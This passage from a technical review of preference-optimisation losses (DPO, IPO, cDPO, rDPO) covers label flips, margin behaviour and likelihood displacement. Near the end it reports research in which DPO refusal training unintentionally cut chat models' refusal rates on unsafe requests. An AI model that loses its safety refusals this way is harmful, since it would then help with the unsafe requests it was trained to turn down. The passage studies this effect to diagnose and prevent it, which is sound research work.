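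Azar and colleagues' other two experiments are weaker evidence. One is meant to show that DPO eliminates any response that never wins, which would matter more in practice because a small dataset contains many such responses. The paper reports this result for response c, but the dataset it prints contains only two contradictory labels, a over b and b over a. With a softmax, the log-ratio between a and b does not depend on c's parameter, so neither loss gives that parameter any gradient, and the printed data cannot produce the reported curves. The general claim still holds for a response that appears in the data and always loses.

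The last experiment used four responses with partly circular preferences. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, which beat each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favoured the first. They attribute DPO's choice to the first response's 99% win rate over the second. But when all comparisons are equally frequent, Bradley-Terry learning ranks responses by average win rate, which is 69% for the fourth response and 50% for the first. A fully trained DPO model should therefore also favour the fourth, so something else, such as uneven sampling, must explain the reported difference.

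### Shared parameters and short training

A bandit model can adjust each response independently, but a language model uses the same weights for all responses, which can keep margins finite. For example, if a model cannot tell a group of very similar pairs apart, and 80% of their labels favour the shorter answer, its best common margin is log 4 rather than infinity. Whether this limits real models depends on their capacity. Fisch and colleagues point out that a language model can have billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs, so it may be able to fit every label separately, including the wrong ones.

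Sharing parameters also introduces errors. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the model can express, with "closest" depending on how often each pair appears in the data. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a single parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The model can favour the first response over the third only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. DPO does this if most comparisons are between the first and the third. At β = 10, the probabilities move from a third each to about 37%, 30% and 33%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. This happens even though the margins stay finite and the labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

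The argument also differs from practice in training length. Tang and colleagues show that all smooth losses in their family resemble a squared loss near m = 0. For DPO, that squared loss has its minimum at m = 2. In a short run with small margins, DPO therefore behaves much like IPO with a target four times as high, and the two methods behave differently only at larger margins.

Tang and colleagues also observe that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well when they are not. This is true of raters, but it does not help when the dataset records only one label for each pair. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's unconstrained optimum in that case does not depend on the reference model, whereas IPO's does. They attribute the resemblance between DPO-trained models and their reference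 models to implicit constraints such as early stopping, weight decay and limited capacity.

These constraints weaken the original case for DPO. DPO matches RLHF at the unconstrained optimum, but Hu and colleagues prove that the two can differ once a constraint applies. In a three-response test, they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The trained models were nearly identical without the penalty and differed more as the penalty grew. A developer who uses early stopping to keep margins from growing without limit therefore cannot assume that DPO has found the RLHF solution.

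### One target for every pair

IPO's target of ½ corresponds to a Bradley-Terry preference of 62%. That is close to right for a stable 60–40 split, too high for an even split and far too low for a clear preference. Rho (2025) objects in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that using the same target for every pair exaggerates weak preferences and suppresses strong ones. IPO also performed much worse than DPO in Rho's summarisation test.

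The objection is correct for an isolated pair with one label. It is less accurate for IPO's fitted solution, because repeated labels and links between pairs can produce different margins, as they did in the three-response experiment. Most offline datasets have few such links. For DPO, *GaugeVLM* proves that if all labels are certain and the margins must add up to a fixed total, the loss is lowest when every pair has the same margin. A limit on total movement, a simplified picture of early stopping, would therefore make DPO's margins uniform too.

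Researchers who reject a uniform target disagree about what should replace it. Rho uses a reward model to raise the target for pairs with small reward gaps, on the grounds that these pairs are the most informative, and to lower it for obvious ones. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) does the opposite, setting larger targets for clear pairs and smaller ones for ambiguous pairs. Which approach is better depends on why the gap is small. A larger target may help the model learn a subtle but real difference, but if the responses are nearly tied, the label is close to random and the larger target makes the model fit noise, a risk Rho acknowledges.

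Hu and colleagues raise a different objection to uniformity, this time across prompts. Their ideal is a model whose relative probabilities match how often raters prefer each response. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if a loss from a broad family including DPO and IPO moves the model closer to this ideal on prompts where the reference is poor, it must also move the model away from the ideal on prompts where the reference had already reached it. For example, suppose the reference gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, which already match the raters' preferences. DPO with unlimited labels and β = 1 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. A developer who wants the single best answer might welcome this change, but one who wants output to reflect the range of preferences would not.

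### A fixed ratio with no fixed level

Bounding the margin m does not stop both responses from becoming less likely, because m stays the same if both lose probability by the same factor, as the first worked pair showed. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that IPO, like DPO, therefore controls only how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one.

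Azar and colleagues' own analysis contains an example. They prove that IPO has a unique best model if μ covers every response that the reference model can produce. If it does not, there can be infinitely many. Suppose the reference gives three responses equal probability, but the dataset compares only the first two, with the first winning. At β = 1, IPO asks for the first to be e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as the second. All of these models satisfy it perfectly:

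| Model | Preferred response | Rejected response | Response in no pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| B | 41.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| C | 0.62% | 0.38% | 99% |

Model B keeps the third response at its reference probability, while model C gives almost no probability to either response in the dataset, yet the loss is the same for both models. A language model can produce vastly more responses than any dataset contains, so nearly all possible outputs, like the third response, are absent from the data. The solution that training reaches, among those with equal loss, depends on the starting point, the optimiser and how the network shares its parameters. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a term that keeps the model likely to produce the supervised fine-tuning data, which restrains the level of its probabilities as well as their ratios.

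## What random label flips do, and losses that correct for them

A language model shares its parameters across pairs, so the margins of similar pairs tend to move together. Random flips therefore partly cancel the effect of correct labels, which makes the shared margin smaller without reversing it.

### A shared margin shrinks but keeps its sign

Suppose a dataset has many pairs in which one summary is accurate and the other contains invented facts. Every careful rater prefers the accurate one, but a random 10% of the labels are flipped. Suppose also that the model cannot distinguish between these pairs, so it gives them all the same margin m in favour of the accurate summary. On a flipped pair, the margin in favour of the summary labelled as preferred is therefore −m.

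At m = 3, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of σ(−3) = 0.047 and a flipped pair has a weight of σ(3) = 0.953. The correct labels make up 90% of the data and push the margin up with a combined force of 0.9 × 0.047 = 0.043. The flipped labels push it down with a force of 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.095, so the margin falls. The two forces balance when

(1 − ε) · σ(−m) = ε · σ(m), which gives m = log((1 − ε)/ε).

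For ε = 0.1 this is log 9, or about 2.20. With clean labels the margin would grow without limit, so here the flips keep it finite.

Liang and colleagues prove the general result for preferences that are not certain. If a share p of raters prefers a response and random flips reduce its share of the labels to P, DPO's best fit is P, and the margin settles at log(P/(1 − P)):

| Flip rate | Margin if 100% prefer the response | Margin if 90% do | Margin if 60% do |
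|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The margin stays positive at every flip rate below 50%. Even a margin of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the better response by 58 at β = 0.1. For weak preferences, a flip rate of ε multiplies the margin by about 1 − 2ε, so a 20% flip rate has roughly the same effect on the best model as raising β by two thirds.

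Random label flips cancel out only when there are enough similar pairs. If 40% of labels are wrong, the majority label is wrong in 32% of groups of five pairs, 15% of groups of 25 and about 2% of groups of 101. A model that can recognise each pair individually is effectively working with groups of one, so it can fit the flipped labels as well as the correct ones.

Results from longer training are consistent with such memorisation. Liang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels on Reddit summaries and trained Mistral-7B on them. Its win rate against reference summaries fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. Llama-2-7B's win rate fell from 42.4% to 39.2%, a change within sampling error for 500 test prompts. Without added flips, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 49.0% after the first pass to 53.6% after the second.

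### When the model still orders new pairs correctly

Im and Li prove that a model can learn the right ordering from a heavily flipped dataset, under conditions that rule out memorisation. In their simplified task, each response is a single token. The prompts belong to two classes, and the preferred token for one class is the rejected token for the other. The model represents each prompt as an embedding vector, and the embeddings of each class cluster around one direction on a sphere.

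The trained model will almost certainly misorder very few new pairs if the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the dataset is large enough, the flip rate is below a threshold, and training ends while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The threshold approaches 50% as the number of pairs N grows, with a gap that shrinks like √(log N / N). The theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC.

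At the first training step, every pair has the same weight, so the update follows the average of the labelled examples. Random flips at rate ε multiply the expected average by 1 − 2ε, which shortens it without changing its direction. A shorter average is harder to distinguish from sampling error, so estimating its direction takes more data. Im and Li find that for loosely clustered data, the number of pairs N must grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. At a flip rate of 40%, this is 25 times the requirement for clean labels.

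How tightly the data cluster matters a great deal. Under the theorem's conditions, the error rate is at most a constant times

exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where d is the number of embedding dimensions and γ measures tightness. With d = 4,096, as in the Llama models that Im and Li discuss, the exponential is 0.02 at γ = 0.1 but 0.37 at γ = 0.05. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as clusters loosen. Near a flip rate of 50%, the error instead rises roughly in a straight line towards one half.

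They first checked this shape with a linear model on artificial 512-dimensional data, averaging 100 runs per setting. Accuracy stayed high up to larger flip rates when the clusters were tighter or the dataset was bigger. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements about two behaviours, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. The separation between the average embeddings of the two classes was 18.3 for statements about willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals with agents that one cannot communicate with), but only 5.1 for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the safety statements began its steady decline at lower flip rates.

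Separation also depends on the model. On the safety statements, it was 7.2 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which withstood flips best, and 3.3 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which withstood them worst. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and choosing a noise-aware method if it is low. But their accuracy measure depends only on the sign of the margin, and their experiments used single-token answers, which are much simpler than the long responses in most preference datasets.

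### What flips cost in output quality

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered win rate by 20 to 30 points only once noise exceeded 40%. Below 30% noise, the same increase lowered win rate by less than ten points. Their abstract includes the widely repeated claim that ten more points of noise can lower win rate by 30 points, but omits the flip rates at which this applies. Models trained with 45% noise still beat their starting model more than half the time, while those trained on purely random labels did slightly worse than the starting model.

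A curve of this shape fits the factor 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% cuts the factor by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising it from 40% to 50% cuts the factor from 0.2 to 0.

The experiments used T5-Large (770 million parameters) on summarisation and dialogue. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model, grouped them into four pairs and ran DPO at β = 0.5 with 5 to 10 random seeds. The reward model that supplied the true labels also judged the trained models' outputs. Using a reward model gives precise control over noise, but the study cannot show how people would have rated the outputs.

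Stronger regularisation did not offset the noise. Raising β sometimes made the results worse, and higher dropout, which disables more of the network at random during training, clearly did. If flips have already shrunk the shared margins, a higher β shrinks the change in the model further, which may explain why raising it did not help.

Liang and colleagues later ran DPO with added label flips on two larger models. The table gives win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, for the two instruction datasets and against a reference summary for Reddit.

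| Model and training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

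Flipping 40% of the labels lowered scores by 4 to 22 points, with the largest drops on summaries. The original labels also contain errors, so the first column isn't a clean baseline. If 20% of them were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would bring the total to 44%. The 90.6% is the published score of another team's model, so the first drop in that row may partly reflect differences in training.

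### Conservative DPO charges for the margin

If the flip rate is known, the loss can include it. The chance of the recorded label is then (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the exact loss is minus the logarithm of this sum. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that a simpler expression is never smaller than the exact loss:

(1 − ε) · [−log σ(m)] + ε · [−log σ(−m)].

This is conservative DPO, or cDPO, which they credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors. It treats each record as a vote of 1 − ε for the recorded order and a vote of ε for the reverse, an old technique in classification called label smoothing. The two logarithms differ by exactly m, so the loss simplifies to

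−log σ(m) + εm.

The cDPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty εm on the margin m. The penalty lowers the gradient weight on a pair from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε. This weight reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε) and is negative above that, so training reduces larger margins. With ε = 0.2, the margin on a single pair stops growing at log 4, or about 1.39.

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for any preference rate. The best fit under label smoothing is p + ε − 2pε, where p is the share of labels favouring the response. Random flips shrink preferences by the same formula, so cDPO shrinks the shared margin a second time on a dataset that already contains flips. If 90% of raters prefer a response, the clean margin is 2.20. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO settles at 1.05, and cDPO with ε = 0.2 settles at 0.59.

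Smoothing also helps when no labels are flipped. Huang and colleagues treat a single label as a noisy estimate of what a population of raters would say. Without smoothing, the gradient from one label is correct on average but varies with the rater who supplied it. At a smoothing level of ½, the gradient no longer varies, but it contains no information about the preference. The best level under squared error is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who prefer one of the two responses. This gives 0.48 for a 60–40 split and 0.095 for a 95–5 split. The best level is therefore close to ½ for a pair that divides raters almost evenly, even if nobody made a mistake.

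### Robust DPO pays for it

Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO, or rDPO, to undo the shrinkage. They wanted a loss that can be computed from flipped labels but equals the clean DPO loss on average. Write L(m) for −log σ(m) and try a combination aL(m) + bL(−m), where m is the recorded margin. A correct record, with probability 1 − ε, contributes this expression, and a flipped record contributes the same one with m and −m exchanged. The average equals the clean loss L(m) if

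(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0.

The solution is a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the rDPO loss is

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The reversed order now has a negative coefficient. Using the same identity as before, the loss simplifies to

−log σ(m) − (ε/(1 − 2ε)) · m.

Where cDPO charges for the margin, rDPO pays for it. The weight on every pair rises by ε/(1 − 2ε), or one third at ε = 0.2. A correctly labelled pair with m = 3 has a weight of 0.381. If the label is flipped, the recorded margin is −3 and the weight is 1.286 in the wrong direction. Averaging over flips gives

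0.8 × 0.381 − 0.2 × 1.286 = 0.047,

which is DPO's weight on clean data. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. Their defence is that correct pairs are more common and also get a harder push.

The table compares the three losses at ε = 0.2. The weights are for a pair as recorded. The last row assumes that 90% of raters prefer the better response and that 20% of labels are flipped.

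| | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term added to the DPO loss | none | +0.2m | −0.33m |
| Weight at m = −3 | 0.953 | 0.753 | 1.286 |
| Weight at m = 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 |
| Weight at m = 3 | 0.047 | −0.153 | 0.381 |
| Weight as m grows without limit | 0 | −0.2 | 0.333 |
| Best margin, single pair | infinite | 1.39 | infinite |
| Best margin, many similar pairs | 1.05 | 0.59 | 2.20 |

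### Removing bias does not prevent memorisation

The last two rows show that cDPO and rDPO solve different problems. The following comparison is derived from their formulas, not from experiments. On a single pair, the rDPO loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2 it is about −3.3 at m = 10 and −10 at m = 30, and the gradient weight never drops below one third. Under plain gradient descent, a freely moving margin therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas in DPO it grows only logarithmically. If the label is flipped, the loss keeps falling without limit as the model fits the error.

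On a group of similar pairs, rDPO has a finite optimal margin only if the labels disagree enough. With ε = 0.2, this means fewer than 80% must agree. Suppose the group has ten pairs and each label favours the better response with probability 74%, because that response is preferred 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped. About half the time, at least eight of the ten labels will favour it, and the margin will have no finite optimum. With plain DPO, this happens only when all ten labels agree.

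Removing the bias increases variance. rDPO is the smoothed loss with a negative smoothing level, −⅓ at ε = 0.2, so it amplifies each label, whereas cDPO softens it. This multiplies the variance of the gradient from one label by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

A biased loss can also recover the right shared margin. Chowdhury and colleagues derived cDPO from the exact likelihood, but rejected the likelihood itself because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. Its minimum is still correct on many similar pairs, where the best fit makes the predicted label rate equal the observed one, which happens exactly when σ(m) equals the clean preference rate. On a single pair, the loss keeps falling towards −log(1 − ε) as the margin grows to infinity, and the pair's weight fades to zero.

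### What the error bound guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO approaches the optimal model as the dataset grows, under stated assumptions. In the simplest case, the average reward of the trained model falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

√κ / (sβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the number of parameters. κ measures how well the reference model's responses cover the features that determine reward, and it is smaller when coverage is better. The constant s is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the allowed margins. Setting ε to zero gives a bound for plain DPO on clean labels, which the paper describes as the first of its kind.

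Flips affect the bound only through the factor 1/(1 − 2ε). To keep the same bound, the number of pairs must grow by the square of this factor, the same scaling Im and Li found for ordering new pairs. For example, 10,000 pairs with 20% of labels flipped give the same bound as about 3,600 clean ones.

The proof assumes that flips are random with a known rate below 50%, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reference model covers every relevant feature. It also assumes that the model being trained is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are a linear function of fixed features apart from a normalising term. A language model in which only the last layer is trained would fit this description. For neural networks in general, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a weaker bound, with an extra term that remains however much data there is.

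The theorem also requires parameters to stay within a fixed range, which limits the margins. The slope s is 0.045 if margins can reach 3 but only 0.000045 if they can reach 10, which makes the bound about a thousand times looser. The theorem therefore excludes the runaway margins that the rDPO loss encourages on isolated pairs. With billions of trainable parameters and far fewer pairs, d/n is much greater than one and the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. It is better evidence of how the harm from flips scales than of how well a fully fine-tuned language model will perform.

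### Tests on film reviews and dialogue

The first test of rDPO used IMDb film reviews. A GPT-2 Large model continued the first 20 tokens of a review, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped each label with 40% probability and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table gives the average score of the trained models' reviews.

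| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This striking result comes from a task that suits rDPO well. Positive sentiment alone decides every pair, so thousands of labels give evidence about the same property. Training made only about 1.6 passes over the data, which left little opportunity for memorisation, and the noise was exactly the kind the loss assumes. The score of 0.99 is also close to the maximum, and it does not measure whether the reviews had become repetitive.

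The size of the updates may also have contributed. At a flip rate of 40%, the initial weight is 2.5 for rDPO, 0.5 for DPO and 0.1 for cDPO. Unless the optimiser rescaled gradients, which would largely remove this difference, the methods effectively trained at very different speeds.

The rDPO correction also improved RLHF. With 40% of labels flipped, PPO achieved an average score of 0.78 with a standard reward model, 0.87 with one trained with label smoothing and 0.94 with one trained with the rDPO correction. Label smoothing therefore helped when applied to a separate reward model, although cDPO, which applies it to the DPO loss, had ended below plain DPO.

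The second test used HH-RLHF without added flips. The true flip rate was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO and found that 0.1 ordered test pairs best. They then compared each trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones and reported the improvement in win rate over the SFT model:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
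| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

Llama-2-13B-chat was the judge for the smaller model and GPT-4 for the larger one. rDPO came first both times, but its lead over DPO was modest and the results have no error bars. The evidence that rDPO beats cDPO is weaker still, because Chowdhury and colleagues tuned ε for rDPO and used the same value for cDPO. Later comparisons by other researchers found less consistent gains for rDPO.

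The chosen ε is also hard to interpret as a flip rate. It is well below the 25% of labels that Yeh and colleagues reversed, perhaps because many of those reversals reflect disagreement, or because a larger ε makes training less stable. The test labels also contain errors.

### One flip rate for every pair

Both corrections need the flip probability, which cannot be determined from the labels alone. If 74% of labels on similar pairs favour one response, the true preference could be 90% with 20% of labels flipped, or 74% with none flipped. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains that users of its training library set the assumed flip probability for either method through the label_smoothing argument, which ranges from 0 to 0.5 and defaults to zero. Raising it limits the margin in cDPO but increases it in rDPO.

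Liang and colleagues point out that rDPO's guarantee holds only when the assumed rate exactly matches the true one. The consequences of an error are lopsided. Take again a 90% preference with a true flip rate of 20%, for which the clean margin is 2.20:

| Flip rate assumed by rDPO | Best shared margin |
|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 3.89 |
| 30% | infinite |

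Setting rDPO's assumed flip rate too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but at 26% or more the loss has no finite optimum, even with unlimited data. A cautious developer would therefore set the rate below the best available estimate.

Even with the correct average flip rate, rDPO fails if flips are unevenly distributed. Suppose half of the pairs have no flips and the other half have a flip rate of 40%, perhaps because the responses are long or technical. With the rate set to the average, 20%, rDPO overcorrects the clean half, where the margin grows without limit, and undercorrects the other half, where the margin settles at 0.55 instead of 2.20. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold with the average rate when flip rates vary, but it concerns only the sign of the margin. It could also fail if flips depend on content, because such flips can change the direction of the average example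 as well as its length.

If some kinds of pair have their labels flipped more than half the time, assuming a single flip rate below 50% for all pairs cannot restore the right preference direction for those pairs. This is a reason to estimate a separate rate for each pair, as Xu and colleagues do.

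## Why preferred responses can lose probability

Correcting for flipped labels changes how large the margin m becomes, but a loss that depends only on m does not control how likely the preferred response is. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 30% each, and training changes these to 10% and 1%. At β = 0.1, the margin has risen from 0 to 0.23 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58, but the preferred response is a third as likely as before. The combined probability of all other responses has risen from 40% to 89%. Final probabilities of 50% for the preferred response and 5% for the rejected one would have given the same loss.

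*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, which it defines as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the dataset's preferred responses. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as a rewording of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as the opposite answer. Almost any displacement is catastrophic on mathematics problems, because few responses are correct.

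The effect is common and extends beyond the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO also lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses on held-out pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell for a small model, Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's dialogues.

### How pushing one response down can lower both

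The two parts of the DPO gradient, one for each response, change the same weights. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. When a model trains on a single pair in very small steps, the log-probability of the preferred response changes at a rate proportional to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

The term ‖g_w‖² is the direct effect of raising the preferred response's probability. The dot product g_w · g_l is the side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability, and it is positive when weight changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. If the dot product exceeds ‖g_w‖², the preferred response loses probability. The margin still grows, because its rate of change is proportional to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative.

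Displacement on a single pair requires the rejected response to have a larger gradient than the preferred one, because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. SFT on the preferred responses may make this difference in gradient size more likely, since a response the model already predicts with near certainty has a small gradient.

### One prompt and one token

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training pairs, long responses or the SFT phase. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment without most of these complications. They used the Persona dataset, in which each prompt contains a statement and the model says in one token whether it agrees. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single random prompt, repeating this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the average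 probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest fall during training.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no"; "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
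| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, probability moved to benign variants of the preferred token, such as "Yes" with a space in front. It also moved to opposite answers when the two tokens had similar meanings. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" almost to zero and sharply raised that of "Yes".

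Razin and colleagues found similar results in models trained without an initial SFT stage, and with IPO, despite its bounded margins. The falls in the table are the largest in each run and come from training on one prompt, so they are weak evidence of the typical size of the effect on a full dataset.

### Why the opposite answer can gain

A language model converts the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. It also stores a vector W_z for each token z, the token's unembedding. The dot product W_z · h is the token's score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Razin and colleagues simplify the problem by treating h as freely adjustable, although in a real model it is the output of a network. DPO on one-token responses then moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the difference between the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. For any other token z,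 this movement changes the logit in proportion to

W_z · (W_w − W_l).

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Let the unembeddings be −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The direction for preferring "No" over "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1. Moving h by one unit in this direction changes the logit of "Never" by −2, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Yes" by +1. This raises "No" relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

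The same thing can happen with real unembeddings, which have far more dimensions. Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" cancels much of the negative meaning they share. The difference may have little to do with "No", and Razin and colleagues found that it often had a large component at right angles to the preferred token's unembedding. Since unembeddings tend to encode meaning as directions, the tokens that gain probability can be unrelated to the preferred token or opposite to it in meaning.

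Training also changes the unembeddings, and this part of the update pushes up the preferred token's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token cannot lose probability in this one-prompt setting if the hidden embedding h stays fixed. The original analysis of the squeezing effect, a shift of probability to outputs that were already likely, kept h fixed, so they conclude that this effect does not fully explain displacement.

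### Finding the pairs responsible

A longer response has a hidden embedding for each token that the model predicts. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors for the preferred response and H_l the sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same structure as the gradient condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. In the underlying theorem, each product of two hidden embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in practice, so they set every coefficient to one. Computing the scores takes a single forward pass over the dataset.

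To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained a separate model on each subset. Ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred responses lost more probability in the higher-scoring subsets and gained probability in the low-scoring ones. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the dot product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings.

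CHES depends on response length as well as similarity. Two identical responses score zero, and a pair scores above zero only if H_l extends further than H_w in the direction of H_w. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a long rejected response tends to raise the score. A length-normalised version avoids this by replacing the sums with averages.

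### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic task, training chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If a pair contained one of each, the refusal was the preferred response. If both were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. They used 85% of the prompts for DPO and kept the rest for testing.

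Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on the test prompts. The training was meant only to increase refusals, with no competing goal such as helpfulness.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". It lowers the probability of one refusal, which can lower the probability of refusing in general. Razin and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained separately on pairs of non-refusals. They also got similar results when they chose the winner at random in pairs where both responses were of the same type, so the drop did not depend on the reward model's judgement.

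They compared three remedies:

| Training | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | Large drop |
| DPO on all pairs, plus a supervised term on preferred responses | No drop |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores | Larger increase than with the supervised term |
| DPO on human-labelled responses from a range of other models | No drop, and preferred responses gained probability |

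Filtering worked best on the original pairs, but only when it removed most of them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but when more were kept, refusals dropped again. CHES scores tended to be lower for pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so a simpler rule that keeps only those pairs might give much of the same benefit on this task. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering improves general instruction following, where no such rule is available.

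### Similar responses and ambiguous labels

The refusal data contained many pairs that were both similar and ambiguous, but the two properties are different. Similarity concerns the text or the model's internal representation of it, while ambiguity concerns how much a label reveals about quality. Either can occur without the other:

| | Clear winner | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| Similar responses | Two proofs that differ by one wrong sign | Two refusals with slightly different wording |
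| Different responses | A correct answer and an irrelevant one | Two good poems on different themes |

The wording of some papers blurs this distinction. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call pairs "noisy" if the model gives both responses similar likelihoods, whether or not the label is right. They object to filtering out such pairs because they may still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, tries small random changes to the weights and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into an update, without applying a margin loss to those pairs.

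Yang and colleagues give two pairs from UltraFeedback as examples of similar responses. In one, the preferred and rejected responses are both "Female." In the other, the only differences are that one response calls Dan "the protagonist" and has him get "a coke" instead of "coke". The second pair could cause displacement. The first has no effect on DPO training because identical responses have identical gradients, which cancel.

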